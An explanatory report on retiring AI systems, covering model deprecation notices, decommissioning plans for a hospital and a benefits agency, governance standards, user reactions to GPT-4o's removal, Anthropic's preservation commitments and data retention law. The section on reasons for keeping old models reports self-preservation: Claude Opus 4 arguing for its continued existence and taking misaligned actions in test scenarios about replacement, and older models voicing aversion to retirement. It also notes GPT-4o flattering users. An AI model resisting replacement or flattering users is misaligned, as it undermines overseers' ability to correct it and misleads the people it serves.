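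A tested fallback offers better protection. The June order named two models, so another Claude model would have worked. If an order covered a whole company, the deployer would need a model from a different supplier or one it runs itself. As a last resort, doctors could write discharge summaries unaided, and the hospital should know how many extra hours that would take each day.

### A calendar for six months' notice

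On 11 June 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down GPT-5 on 11 December. The hypothetical calendar below applies these dates to a hospital that uses GPT-5 to draft discharge summaries. It allows the same 12 weeks for a staged release as the sepsis plan.

| Dates | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11–25 June | Search usage records, code, saved settings and bought-in products for GPT-5 | A list of every use, with an owner for each |
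| 25 June–9 July | Run GPT-5 twice on the test cases and store its answers | A baseline that outlasts the model |
| 9 July–6 August | Choose a replacement, run the same cases, read the negative flips and adjust the prompts | A candidate that meets the production contract |
| 6 August–3 September | Independent review, with time to try a second candidate | The oversight committee's decision |
| 3 September–26 November | Four weeks of silent running, four on a tenth of the wards, four everywhere | Full use of the replacement |
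| 26 November–11 December | Block the hospital's own access to GPT-5 | Any forgotten use fails while staff can still restore it |

The hospital has to record the baseline while the old model is still available, because without it nobody can count negative flips later. The hospital also cannot roll back to GPT-5 after 11 December, so the fallback must be ready by then. If no candidate passes, the hospital will have to retire its own drafting system.

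The hospital should also choose one candidate and stay with it. In the summer, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5. It now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released on 29 September. By that date the hospital would have been near the end of silent running, and switching to the newer model would have meant starting again with about ten weeks left.

This calendar does not work with shorter notice. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o, which would leave one week to find, test and approve a replacement before a 12-week release, and the last few weeks would fall over Christmas and New Year. Anthropic's 60 days' notice is shorter than the release alone. A deployer facing those periods has to do the early work before notice arrives, by keeping its list of uses and its baseline up to date and testing a possible successor every few months.

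### Terms to ask for in a contract

Published policies leave several of these risks with the customer. A deployer with some bargaining power could ask the supplier for:

- a pinned version for a stated minimum period, and a notice period that the supplier cannot shorten by editing its website;
- a narrow definition of the safety and compliance exception, with written reasons whenever the supplier uses it;
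- notice of changes to routing, filters, default settings or data storage that could affect a pinned version, and a report after any fault;
- a version identifier with every response, so that the deployer can later work out which model produced a given draft;
- continued access for a limited time if no replacement passes the deployer's tests (OpenAI already offers some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown);
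- a copy of any fine-tuned model, or at least of the training files and settings;
- a refund, and freedom to buy elsewhere, if a government order or the supplier's own decision cuts off access;
- the same notice from a reseller as from the company that makes the model.

Suppliers may be especially reluctant to provide fine-tuned weights, because a copy could reveal much of the base model. Small customers will often have to accept standard terms, but they can still reduce their dependence by using a model with downloadable weights, as RWTH Aachen did when it made gpt-oss-120b its default. If the deployer runs such a model on its own computers, the developer cannot change or switch off that copy, but the deployer has to secure, maintain and update it.

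## Retiring a system step by step

A hospital that rents a language model gets a shutdown date from its supplier. An organisation that runs its own system has to choose the date, and it may keep putting that off because the system saves money or because other work depends on it. It can make the decision easier by agreeing before launch on the conditions for retiring the system and how the shutdown would work.

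### Why failing systems stay in use

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms in fields such as policing, welfare, hiring and education. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems by the time of the study. This is not a general success rate, because the researchers chose cases with enough public documents to reconstruct events and counted a product as abandoned if even one of its users had dropped it.

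Most of the 24 systems ended because an organisation that built or used them chose to stop, often after publicity. Oregon's Department of Human Services had spent four years on a pilot that predicted child maltreatment, but decided to halt it two weeks after an Associated Press story. When owners resisted, critics had to rely on courts or regulators, which could take years. After an algorithm cut people's home care budgets in Idaho, their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to win a settlement.

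An owner may also disagree that the system is failing. Some algorithms were meant to reduce spending on Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, so their owners wanted the cuts in care that recipients fought. Retirement also takes longer when other work depends on the system. Johnson and colleagues found that owners could drop a stand-alone chatbot much more easily than an algorithm inside a bureaucratic process. After courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people for care, officials scrambled to set up a new process and train human assessors.

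These cases come from public records, which over-represent scandals. An organisation that quietly retires a tool because it costs too much is unlikely to appear in an incident database. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) combines incident reports with a survey of practitioners, partly to include systems that organisations drop before launch.

### Triggers and who can invoke them

In NIST's *Manage*, part of the playbook for its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists five situations that may call for deactivation:

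- the system reaches the end of its life;
- its risks exceed what the organisation tolerates;
- the organisation lacks the capacity to fix it;
- the feasible fixes would not meet legal or other standards;
- monitoring reveals an approaching risk that nobody can fix in time.

Each organisation has to turn these into limits that people can check. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* suggests some for hospitals, including unacceptable differences between patient groups, a heavier burden of false alarms, and clinically important missed cases.

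Suppose a government agency receives 600 applications a week for emergency benefits. A model sorts them into an urgent queue, which caseworkers decide within two days, and a standard queue, which takes three weeks. About 120 of the 600 are truly urgent. The agency could set these triggers before launch:

| Trigger | Limit | Who can invoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed performance floor | The model finds fewer than 80% of urgent claims in a quarterly check | Head of casework |
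| Lost legal basis | A new law or court ruling removes the authority to sort claims this way | Chief legal officer |
| Unsupported components | The supplier stops issuing security fixes and nobody else can provide them | Technical lead |
| Harm | A claimant comes to serious harm after the model misplaces a claim | Any caseworker |
| No accountable owner | The post has been empty for 30 days | Head of internal audit |

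The last trigger matters because nobody is there to notice the other four when a system has no owner. Australian government agencies must now keep a register of the AI uses that their policy covers and name an accountable owner for each, according to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which sets the government's digital standards.

Invoking a trigger should force a decision by a fixed date. In this agency, the service's senior responsible officer has 30 days to retire the system, repair it, or give written reasons for keeping it. The head of internal audit must agree to the decision, because the officer's budget may benefit from the system. If they don't decide in time, the agency suspends the model. A caseworker can therefore start the process by invoking the harm trigger, but cannot end the service alone.

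### What the standards cover

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) covers decommissioning in its last three statements. Statement 40 is about the plan, Statement 41 the shutdown, and Statement 42 the final documents. An agency has to satisfy all seven criteria in these statements to meet the standard. Most of the practical detail is in explanatory notes, which are generally optional according to the standard's introduction.

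That introduction includes AI for administrative decisions in the standard's scope but excludes "automated decision-making", which presumably means software that applies fixed rules. An agency retiring a rule-based benefits calculator would be wise to follow the procedure anyway, since people can depend on the calculator as heavily as on an AI system.

NIST's framework, which it is currently updating, deals with retirement in two places. Manage 2.4 covers switching off systems that do not work as intended, and Govern 1.7 covers an organisation's general policy for retiring systems.

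| Part of the work | Australian statements 40–42 | NIST Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to retire | The plan gives the reason, but there are no triggers | Five situations, with thresholds for the organisation to set |
| Approval | No approver named | The organisation documents who has authority |
| Dependencies and alternatives | Mandatory impact analysis | Suggested, along with backup systems |
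| Telling people | Mandatory | Policies that address users' and communities' concerns |
| Records | Agencies must keep compliance records | Keep evidence for investigations, and store retired models for a set time |
| Equipment | Agencies must disable it, then securely retire or reuse it | No detailed steps |
| Afterwards | A final report | Consider effects on people, and review the causes of a forced shutdown |

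The Australian text is the better checklist for shutting down a system, and NIST gives more help with deciding whether to do so. Neither sets a date for checking whether anyone still relies on the old system.

The UK Department for Education's *Data Decommissioning* (2025) requires approval from a board or senior responsible owner, a test that linked systems still work, and a review afterwards. Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), treats decommissioning as part of a model's life cycle in *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, according to *OSFI New E-23 Model Risk Management Guidelines* (Austin and Ariganello, 2026). Mondaq's *Model risk governance for financial institutions* says that institutions should keep a retired model as a fallback or benchmark and monitor the effects of removing it.

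ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, appears to have less on retirement. NIST has compared its own framework with the final draft of the standard. It matches Govern 1.7 to one item, on operation and monitoring, and Manage 2.4 to four, on intended use, information for users, technical documentation and responsible development. None of the five items is about retirement. A customer should therefore ask to see a supplier's retirement plan even if the supplier is certified under the standard.

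### A plan for the benefits system

In the agency's latest quarterly check, senior caseworkers read 1,000 past applications and judged 200 of them urgent. The model had put only 142 of those (71%) in the urgent queue. The head of casework invokes the performance trigger, an attempted repair fails, and the agency decides to return to human sorting.

| Dates in 2027 | Step and person responsible | Go if | If no-go |
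|---|---|---|---|
| 11–22 January | Impact analysis: senior responsible officer | The analysis covers every affected group, and a temporary safeguard is working | Fix the safeguard first |
| 25 January–5 February | Dependency map: technical lead | A year of access logs shows no connection that is missing from the map | Trace the unknown connection |
| 8 February–12 March | Return to human work: head of casework | Seven trained staff pass a test on past claims | Train for longer, or borrow staff |
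| 15 March–2 April | Notice: communications manager | Claimants, staff and partner organisations have received it, and the agency has dealt with serious objections | Delay the shutdown |
| 5 April–14 May | Staged shutdown: head of casework | Staff sort every claim within one working day | Go back one stage |
| 17–28 May | Revoked credentials: security lead | A week of blocked access breaks nothing else | Restore access and find the user |
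| 31 May–11 June | Archive: records manager | A second person can open it and reproduce 20 old results | Do not wipe any equipment |
| 14–18 June | Sign-off: senior responsible officer and head of internal audit | The file contains evidence that each step passed | Reopen the failed step |
| 13–17 September | Later check: head of internal audit | Nobody still uses the model or its results | Remove the leftover use and check again in December |

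#### Before the shutdown

An orderly retirement takes time, and the model keeps making mistakes in the meantime. It misplaces about 35 urgent claims a week, so it would misplace more than 400 in the 12 weeks before the first stage of the shutdown. The agency therefore needs a temporary safeguard from the start. For example, anyone who states on the form that they cannot pay for food or rent that week could go straight to a caseworker.

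The dependency map lists the sources that feed the model, such as a nightly transfer of income records from the tax office, and the people and software that use its results. The technical lead checks a full year of logs because a two-week sample would probably miss a report that runs once a quarter. The logs won't show whether staff copy the model's results into spreadsheets, so the lead also has to ask them.

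The head of casework then has to work out how many people the agency needs. An experienced caseworker sorts a claim in 12 minutes, but someone out of practice may need 20. At 20 minutes each, 600 claims a week take 200 hours. If each person can spend 30 hours a week on sorting, the agency needs seven people at first and four once they reach full speed.

Those seven take their test on the same 1,000 applications, without seeing the earlier answers. To pass, they must find at least 160 of the 200 urgent claims and mark no more than 250 applications as urgent. Without that limit, they could pass by marking everything as urgent. With 200 urgent claims, a score of 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 74% to 85%. With only 50, the range would be about 67% to 89%, so the staff might be no better than the model.

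Under the notes to the Australian standard, the agency should tell employees, partners and users the schedule, the reasons and the expected effects. Benefit claimants are easy to overlook because they do not use the model. Johnson and colleagues found that people in this position often did not know an algorithm was involved. The agency should write to claimants in plain language and tell them how to ask for a review of an earlier decision. It should also invite objections, because a charity that helps claimants may know of a dependency that the technical lead missed.

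#### During the shutdown

Staff start handling a tenth of the claims on 5 April, half on 19 April and all of them on 3 May. The first stage will include only about 24 urgent claims in two weeks, too few to measure accuracy, so the decision to move to the next stage depends on whether staff can keep up. The model stays on standby until 14 May. Returning to a model that has fallen below its performance floor would be a poor option, but it may be better than leaving hundreds of claims unread.

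Next, the security lead blocks all access to the model for a week, as in the hospital's GPT-5 calendar. If nothing fails, the lead permanently revokes the passwords, software keys and supplier accounts that give access to the model or its data. If the system includes AI agents, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* also requires agencies to shut down each agent securely, decommission its memory, and remove or repurpose its tools and logs. The main standard requires agencies to keep compliance records, so they should copy any relevant logs to the archive before removing them.

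NIST warns against "irregular or indiscriminate" deletion, because investigators may later need a retired system. It says organisations may have to preserve predictions, explanations, and the usernames and passwords without which an old system may not run. An organisation can do this and still revoke access by having the records manager keep a sealed copy of the model, disconnected from the network, with credentials that work only on that copy.

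The agency archives the system before wiping anything, although the Australian standard does not specify that order. The archive may look complete but lack the settings that turned scores into a queue, so a second person tries to reproduce 20 old results from it. Once that succeeds, the agency can wipe or reuse the servers and close its cloud accounts.

At sign-off, the senior responsible officer confirms that the agency has ended the system's contracts and licences and removed it from the lists of live services. The final report also records what went wrong, so that the next project can avoid it.

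#### Three months later

Someone may still be using the old system's results in September. A manager's spreadsheet might contain last year's scores, or a new caseworker might learn the model's old categories from a training manual. *AI Debris* (2026) uses its title phrase to describe such lasting effects on people's behaviour and decisions. It recommends that regulators consider requiring a withdrawal report for high-stakes systems, but leaves testing its proposed indicators to future research. Until there is a tested measure, the auditor can search shared drives for the model's name, read a sample of recent decisions, and ask caseworkers how they now recognise an urgent claim.

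### When staff can no longer do the work

Caseworkers who have relied on a model for years may have forgotten how to sort claims by themselves, and newer ones may never have learned. Sometimes the staff are gone. The US National Eating Disorders Association dismissed its hotline staff shortly before activists reported that its chatbot, Tessa, was giving harmful advice. When the association withdrew Tessa, it no longer had the people who could most easily have taken over.

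An organisation can reduce this risk by never automating all of the work. If the benefits agency sent 5% of claims to caseworkers without the model's result, they would sort 30 a week. For a team of ten, that is three claims each and about six hours of work in total. This may not be enough to keep people competent, so the agency should test them from time to time. The agency could also use the 30 claims to compare caseworkers with the model regularly.

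Practice on single claims does not show whether the team could handle the full load. The Australian standard requires agencies to have continuity plans for critical systems, and its notes recommend testing the plans. The agency could switch the model off for a day every few months and see how many claims are still unsorted that evening.

If the caseworkers have already lost the skill, retiring the model immediately could make things worse. Suppose the seven caseworkers find only 130 of the 200 urgent claims in March, or 65%, compared with the model's 71%. The agency could keep the model for a while and have caseworkers read every claim that it puts in the standard queue. The model misses 29% of urgent claims and the caseworkers miss 35%, so if their mistakes were unrelated, about 10% of urgent claims would get past both (0.29 × 0.35). The real figure would probably be higher, because a badly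 written application is difficult for both. This arrangement takes almost as much staff time as sorting everything by hand, but it protects claimants while the caseworkers regain their skill. It needs an end date, or it could become another way to keep a failing system.

The agency could not do this if a court had ruled the model unlawful. It would have to borrow experienced staff, or pay claimants provisionally while their applications waited. Johnson and colleagues recommend that owners budget for a backup plan, and the cost of these emergency measures is a good reason to do so before launch.

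### Models that cannot be recalled

A deployer can retire only its own use of a system. When cities such as Palo Alto dropped PredPol, a tool for predicting where crime would occur, its maker still had contracts with dozens of other US cities. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the tool, the company renamed itself Geolitica. Another company, SoundThinking, acquired some of Geolitica's technology in 2023.

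PredPol's maker could have ended the service for everyone, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot. If OpenAI found a dangerous fault in gpt-oss-120b, it could remove the file from its own pages, but RWTH Aachen could keep running its copy. The same is true of weights that someone has stolen and posted online. The developer can ask websites to take them down, but it cannot find every private copy, and people who want to use the model for harm will ignore a warning.

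The developer can still help users who want to act responsibly. It can publish a notice that describes the fault and identifies the affected file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. It can also release a corrected version and contact the organisations it knows are using the old one. These measures resemble a product recall, but the developer cannot enforce them.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) quotes NIST's advice that when a system's risks are unacceptable, deployment should "cease in a safe manner" until people can manage them. A developer cannot follow this advice for copies it does not control, so it has to consider the risk before it publishes the weights. Barrett and colleagues recommend controls such as structured access, in which the developer limits who can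 use a model and how, and staged release. For example, a developer could first offer a model for six months through its own servers, where it can still switch the model off, and publish the weights only if no serious fault appears. It still could not recall the published copies if someone found a fault later.

A deployer that runs a downloaded model itself will not receive a shutdown date from anyone. So it should record the model file's hash in its inventory, assign someone to watch for warnings about the model, and set its own date for deciding whether to keep it.

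## Retiring chat models that people rely on

A company that hosts a chat model can withdraw it from everyone at once, which the publisher of downloadable weights cannot do. Most of the people affected are individuals with no contract to negotiate and no say in the retirement date. Some use the model for work, and some have come to treat it as a companion.

### OpenAI removes GPT-4o twice

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025) points out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. Users lost the older models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5, and their existing conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Only the API still offered GPT-4o.

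OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to spare users a confusing menu of models. Users complained almost immediately, and the next day the chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was available to all paying users, and Altman said they would get "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew it again. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the removal "a miss", according to TechBriefly (2025).

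Paying users did not get quite the same service back. In September 2025, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving individual subscribers 15 days' notice. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could keep using it until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task.

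OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had improvements that GPT-4o's users had asked for, including controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI did not define "users". If it meant everyone on ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, hundreds of thousands of people may still have been choosing GPT-4o daily. In that case, the total number of users would also include free users, who had not been able to select GPT-4o since August, so the share among people who could select it would have been higher than 0.1%.

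The notice did not mention safety, although OpenAI had reason to raise it. OpenAI had withdrawn an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and shortly before the August removal it acknowledged that the model sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". A serious risk to some users could justify a quick removal, but it would be harder to reconcile with offering the model to paying customers for six more months.

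Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build replacements. The API offered only a partial substitute. Wu found that on 17 February OpenAI removed the API model that matched ChatGPT's later version of GPT-4o, and that the newest dated version still available was from November 2024.

### What the protesters wanted

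Two studies examined posts on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. These figures include the 6% that did both.

Lai also found that posts about losing the freedom to choose a model were more likely to use the language of rights (28%, compared with 15% of other posts). Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52%) used it. With so few posts, this is weak evidence that the way OpenAI removed the model turned disappointment into protest, but it is consistent with OpenAI's admission that it should have kept the model available for a while.

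Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Of the 27,560 posts that included a specific demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or accept responsibility, and 42% called for access to GPT-4o. A further 12% called for fairer transitions, such as longer notice or an adequate replacement, and 1% called for compensation or similar redress.

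A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted these posts into categories. Wu has so far checked only how it classified people's reasons for wanting GPT-4o, using 200 posts. For the six main reasons, agreement between a human coder and the majority vote of five models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wu has not yet run the same tests on the demands, so the four-point gap between accountability and access could easily disappear.

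Both samples consist of people who joined a protest. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, with an average of ten posts each. The posts show what committed objectors wanted, but not how many users were distressed or whether anyone's health suffered.

Users' attachment to an old model does not prove that it was better for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, treats users' protest at the withdrawal as grief over an attachment rather than a reasoned judgement that the newer models were less capable. Even if that is right, the grief is a harm caused by the withdrawal, and longer notice might reduce it.

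### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic had seen similar reactions. In August 2025 about 200 people held a mock funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3 models, as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), published that November, the company promised to:

- keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists;
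- write a report on each model when it is deprecated;
- interview the model about its development and use, and record any preferences about future models.

Anthropic did not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial interview before it retired Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's answers were generally neutral about retirement and included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page for people changing models.

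Anthropic's promise to keep model weights means a retired model could be brought back, but it does not determine what a buyer or liquidator would do with the weights if Anthropic ceased to exist.

### Claude Opus 3 after retirement

Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of the Claude website, and to API customers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic chose this model because many users and researchers valued its character.

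In its interview, Opus 3 gave answers about wanting to share its "musings, insights, or creative works". Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. The company planned to post a weekly essay for at least three months. Staff would review each essay but not edit it, and would rarely veto one.

Because Anthropic proposed the blog, the interview is poor evidence that the model independently wanted one. Anthropic cautions that context, including how much a model trusts the company, can bias the model's answers. The company has not committed to treating other models the same way, and it retired six more between February and August 2026.

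### The reasons for keeping old models

Anthropic gives four reasons for limiting the harm of retiring models. Harm to users is the best supported, given the reaction to GPT-4o's retirement, though it is unclear how many people are affected.

The second is research, because scientists need old models to repeat earlier work and to find out how newer ones differ. For example, after GPT-4o mini leaves the API in January 2027, other researchers will no longer be able to use it there to rerun the classification in Wu's study. Stored weights would solve this only if OpenAI gave researchers access to them.

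The third reason is safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes tests with fictional scenarios in which the model faced replacement. According to Anthropic, the model argued for its continued existence and strongly preferred ethical means, but took "concerning misaligned" actions when the scenario left it no other option. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thinks this summary should be qualified somewhat on how willing the model was.

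Anthropic hopes that models will be less likely to resist retirement if it is less final. Its announcement includes no test of that idea, but researchers could test it fairly easily by running the same scenarios with and without telling the model that the company will preserve its weights, then comparing how often it misbehaves. Anthropic accepts that training is also part of the solution.

Training also makes later results harder to interpret. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models express strong aversion to their retirement and newer ones express much less. She suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. Developers may equally have trained them to give calmer answers, and a change in what models write is not enough to tell these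 explanations apart.

The last reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that retirement might matter to the model itself. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, that is, whether their interests count for their own sake. Its welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4 found a consistent aversion to harm in the model's statements and behaviour. But a system trained on human writing could make such statements and choices without feeling anything. Most AI researchers dispute that current models are conscious, according to Fortune (2026).

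If they are right, there is no welfare case for retirement interviews, though the interviews still benefit users and researchers. However, The Decoder accused Anthropic of "humanizing" its models, and publishing a retired model's reflections may encourage the kind of attachment that makes the next retirement painful.

### What it costs to keep them

Keeping a model available is much more expensive than storing it. A server must load the weights into memory before it can answer anyone, so even a model with few users takes up hardware. Anthropic says that cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves, but it gives no amounts. The amounts would affect whether users could afford to keep an old model running. If it cost $2 million a month, 200,000 subscribers would each have to pay $10 a month to cover the cost, but 2,000 subscribers would each have to pay $1,000.

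Storing a retired model's weights is cheap, but someone could steal them. Old models are usually less capable than newer ones, which limits what a thief would gain. The risk is greater if the company withdrew the model because it was dangerous, and Anthropic's promise to keep all released models has no exception for such models.

These arguments apply to different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who benefits | Main cost or risk |
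|---|---|---|
| Store the weights offline | Nobody immediately, but the company can restore the model later | Theft, and any personal data in the weights |
| Give access on request | Researchers, and users with a particular need | Some serving costs, and staff time to assess requests |
| Keep the model open to paying users | Anyone willing to subscribe | Full serving costs, and continued exposure to the model's faults |

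If a model worsens some users' delusions, offering access only on request would let researchers study the problem without exposing everyone else to it. A harmless but unpopular model could stay available to anyone who covers the cost of running it.

### Who oversees the choice

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves which models to withdraw. Anthropic says it is still developing frameworks for continued access. It has promised to preserve its retirement reports but has not promised to publish them, so outsiders may be unable to check its reasoning. If models did have interests, another problem would be that the company that saves money by retiring a model also interviews it and interprets its answers.

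A company can give others more influence by consulting them before it sets a retirement date, although it can still ignore their answers. In August 2025, OpenAI learned what users thought only from complaints after it removed the model. A survey could have revealed the problem earlier. It should go to a random sample of the model's recent users, because an open invitation would mostly attract the strongest supporters. The company should also ask clinicians, since a person who has become dependent on a chatbot may not recognise the harm.

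Published criteria for retiring models would bind OpenAI more tightly. Altman said in August 2025 that the company would "watch usage" to decide how long to support GPT-4o, but he did not say how low usage would have to fall before it was retired. Platformer recommends at least several months' notice except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. A rule requiring 90 days' notice would have kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until 29 April 2026.

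A company that retires models based on low usage can cause the low usage itself, by hiding a model in a menu or limiting it to paying customers. The retirement rule should therefore count only people who can select the model, and should also require evidence that the replacement works for their main uses.

An outside reviewer could check such evidence, including usage data and safety reports that the company does not want to publish. The reviewer would need enough independence to disagree, which is difficult if the company chooses and pays them. They could have the power to delay a routine retirement until the company had met its own criteria. The company could still retire a model immediately for safety reasons, and the reviewer would examine that decision afterwards. It would be unreasonable to let the reviewer force a company to run an unsafe model, or to run any model at a loss indefinitely.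 In the case of GPT-4o, the reviewer could have asked, before the 15 days began, what the 0.1% was a percentage of.

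## Deciding which data and records to keep or delete

After an organisation switches a system off, it still holds what the system used and produced. The benefits agency that returned to human sorting in 2027 still has the model and years of applications, scores and complaints. One claimant may want the agency to delete her record because it describes her debts and illnesses. Another may need the same kind of record to prove that the model put an urgent claim in the three-week queue. Deletion protects people from leaks and misuse, but it can also destroy the evidence that auditors, courts and the people a system harmed need to establish what happened.

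European law contains duties on both sides, so the agency has to work out which of them applies to each record.

### Duties to delete

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Under Article 5(1)(e), an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. It may keep data longer for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest, with safeguards. The article sets no fixed period, so each organisation has to choose one and be able to defend it.

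Article 17 gives people a right to erasure. It applies if, among other grounds, the organisation no longer needs the data, the person withdraws the consent it relied on, or it processed the data unlawfully. The organisation can refuse to the extent that it needs the data for:

- freedom of expression and information;
- a duty under EU or national law, or a public task;
- public health;
- archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair;
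- establishing, exercising or defending legal claims.

The words "to the extent" limit these exceptions. A lawsuit about the order in which the agency handled claims may justify keeping the model's scores, but probably not copies of bank statements that the model never used.

### Duties to keep

Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the system's technical documentation, quality management records and any decisions by outside assessors for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. This duty can end while customers are still using the system.

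The Act's minimum period for logs is much shorter. Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The 2026 Digital Omnibus left both periods unchanged.

An organisation that keeps only the minimum could therefore show an investigator five years later how the designers meant the system to work, but not what it did in a particular case. The two sets of duties also conflict most over logs, because logs usually contain far more personal data than technical documents.

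### A retention schedule for the benefits model

A retention schedule states how long an organisation keeps each kind of record, why, and who approves its destruction. Suppose the benefits agency built the model itself and is in an EU country where people have up to six years to sue over a decision. It retires the model about six months before the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect, so those rules do not bind it, but it can use their retention periods as a guide.

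| Record | Keep until | Reason | Who approves disposal | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (copies of past applications) | 31 December 2027 | Nobody will retrain the model, and the originals remain in the case files | Records manager and chief legal officer | Erase all copies, but keep a list of the claim numbers used |
| Test set (1,000 applications with caseworkers' judgements) | June 2033 | It supports the finding that the model caught only 71% of urgent claims | Records manager and head of internal audit | Remove names now, erase the rest later |
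| Weights, settings and software | June 2033 | Staff may need to rerun a disputed score | Chief legal officer and head of internal audit | Erase the sealed copy and its credentials |
| Decision logs | Six years after each decision | Claimants and courts can check how the model sorted a claim | Senior responsible officer, who approves the rule once | Automatic monthly deletion, with a sample checked |
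| Complaints | Six years after the agency closes the complaint | They may support a claim or reveal a pattern | Records manager, once the complaints team confirms closure | Erase files and shred paper |
| Approval records, including test reports and deletion decisions | June 2037 | They show who decided what, for ten years after retirement | Head of internal audit | Offer them to the national archive, then erase the rest |

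The retention period for decision logs is the hardest to justify. At 600 claims a week, six years of logs cover 187,200 claims, while six months of logs cover 15,600. A thief would gain far less from the smaller set. But if the model misplaced an urgent claim and the claimant complained in the seventh month, there would be no record of her score. The agency can reduce the risk of keeping logs longer by removing anything the model did not use, such as free-text notes, and storing the logs separately from everyday systems.

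Some of these periods depend on each other. The agency made its last decisions with the model in May 2027, so the final logs expire in May 2033, and the agency erases the weights a month later. If it erased the weights in 2028, it would still have a record of each score but could no longer rerun the model to check one. It can erase the training copies early because it could rebuild the set from the list of claim numbers for as long as the case files exist.

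### Reviewing a request to delete

A schedule does not settle requests from individuals. Suppose that in October 2027 a claimant emails the agency and asks it to delete "everything the algorithm had on me". She applied in 2023, when the agency copied her application for training, and again in 2026, when the model sorted her claim. The GDPR normally gives the agency one month to respond. Its staff could review the request as follows:

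1. They check her identity and the scope of the request. The email comes from an address that is not on file, so they ask for confirmation. Otherwise a hostile former partner could destroy evidence she needs. They then list the training copy, the 2026 log, and any place where someone copied her score. If the agency has passed her data to another organisation, it normally has to tell that organisation about an erasure too.
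2. They check for legal holds. A charity is suing over delays in 2026, and the chief legal officer has suspended deletion of that year's logs. The case does not concern how the agency trained the model, and the officer confirms in writing that the training copies are not needed.
3. They check what depends on each record. Her original application supports a benefit she still receives, so erasing it could interrupt her payments. Nothing depends on the training copy.
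4. A second person approves any step that staff cannot reverse. The records manager proposes erasing the training copy and the chief legal officer agrees.
5. They block access to the copy for 14 days before erasing it, in case someone has made a mistake.
6. They record what they erased, who approved it and why, without repeating the contents.

The agency then tells her that it has erased the training copy but is keeping the 2026 log because of the lawsuit. It also tells her that she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court, and it sets a reminder to reconsider keeping the log when the hold ends. Her 2023 application may still influence the model's weights, and staff cannot remove that influence by erasing a file.

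When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from their account immediately, but OpenAI takes up to 30 days to erase it from its systems, according to the company's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

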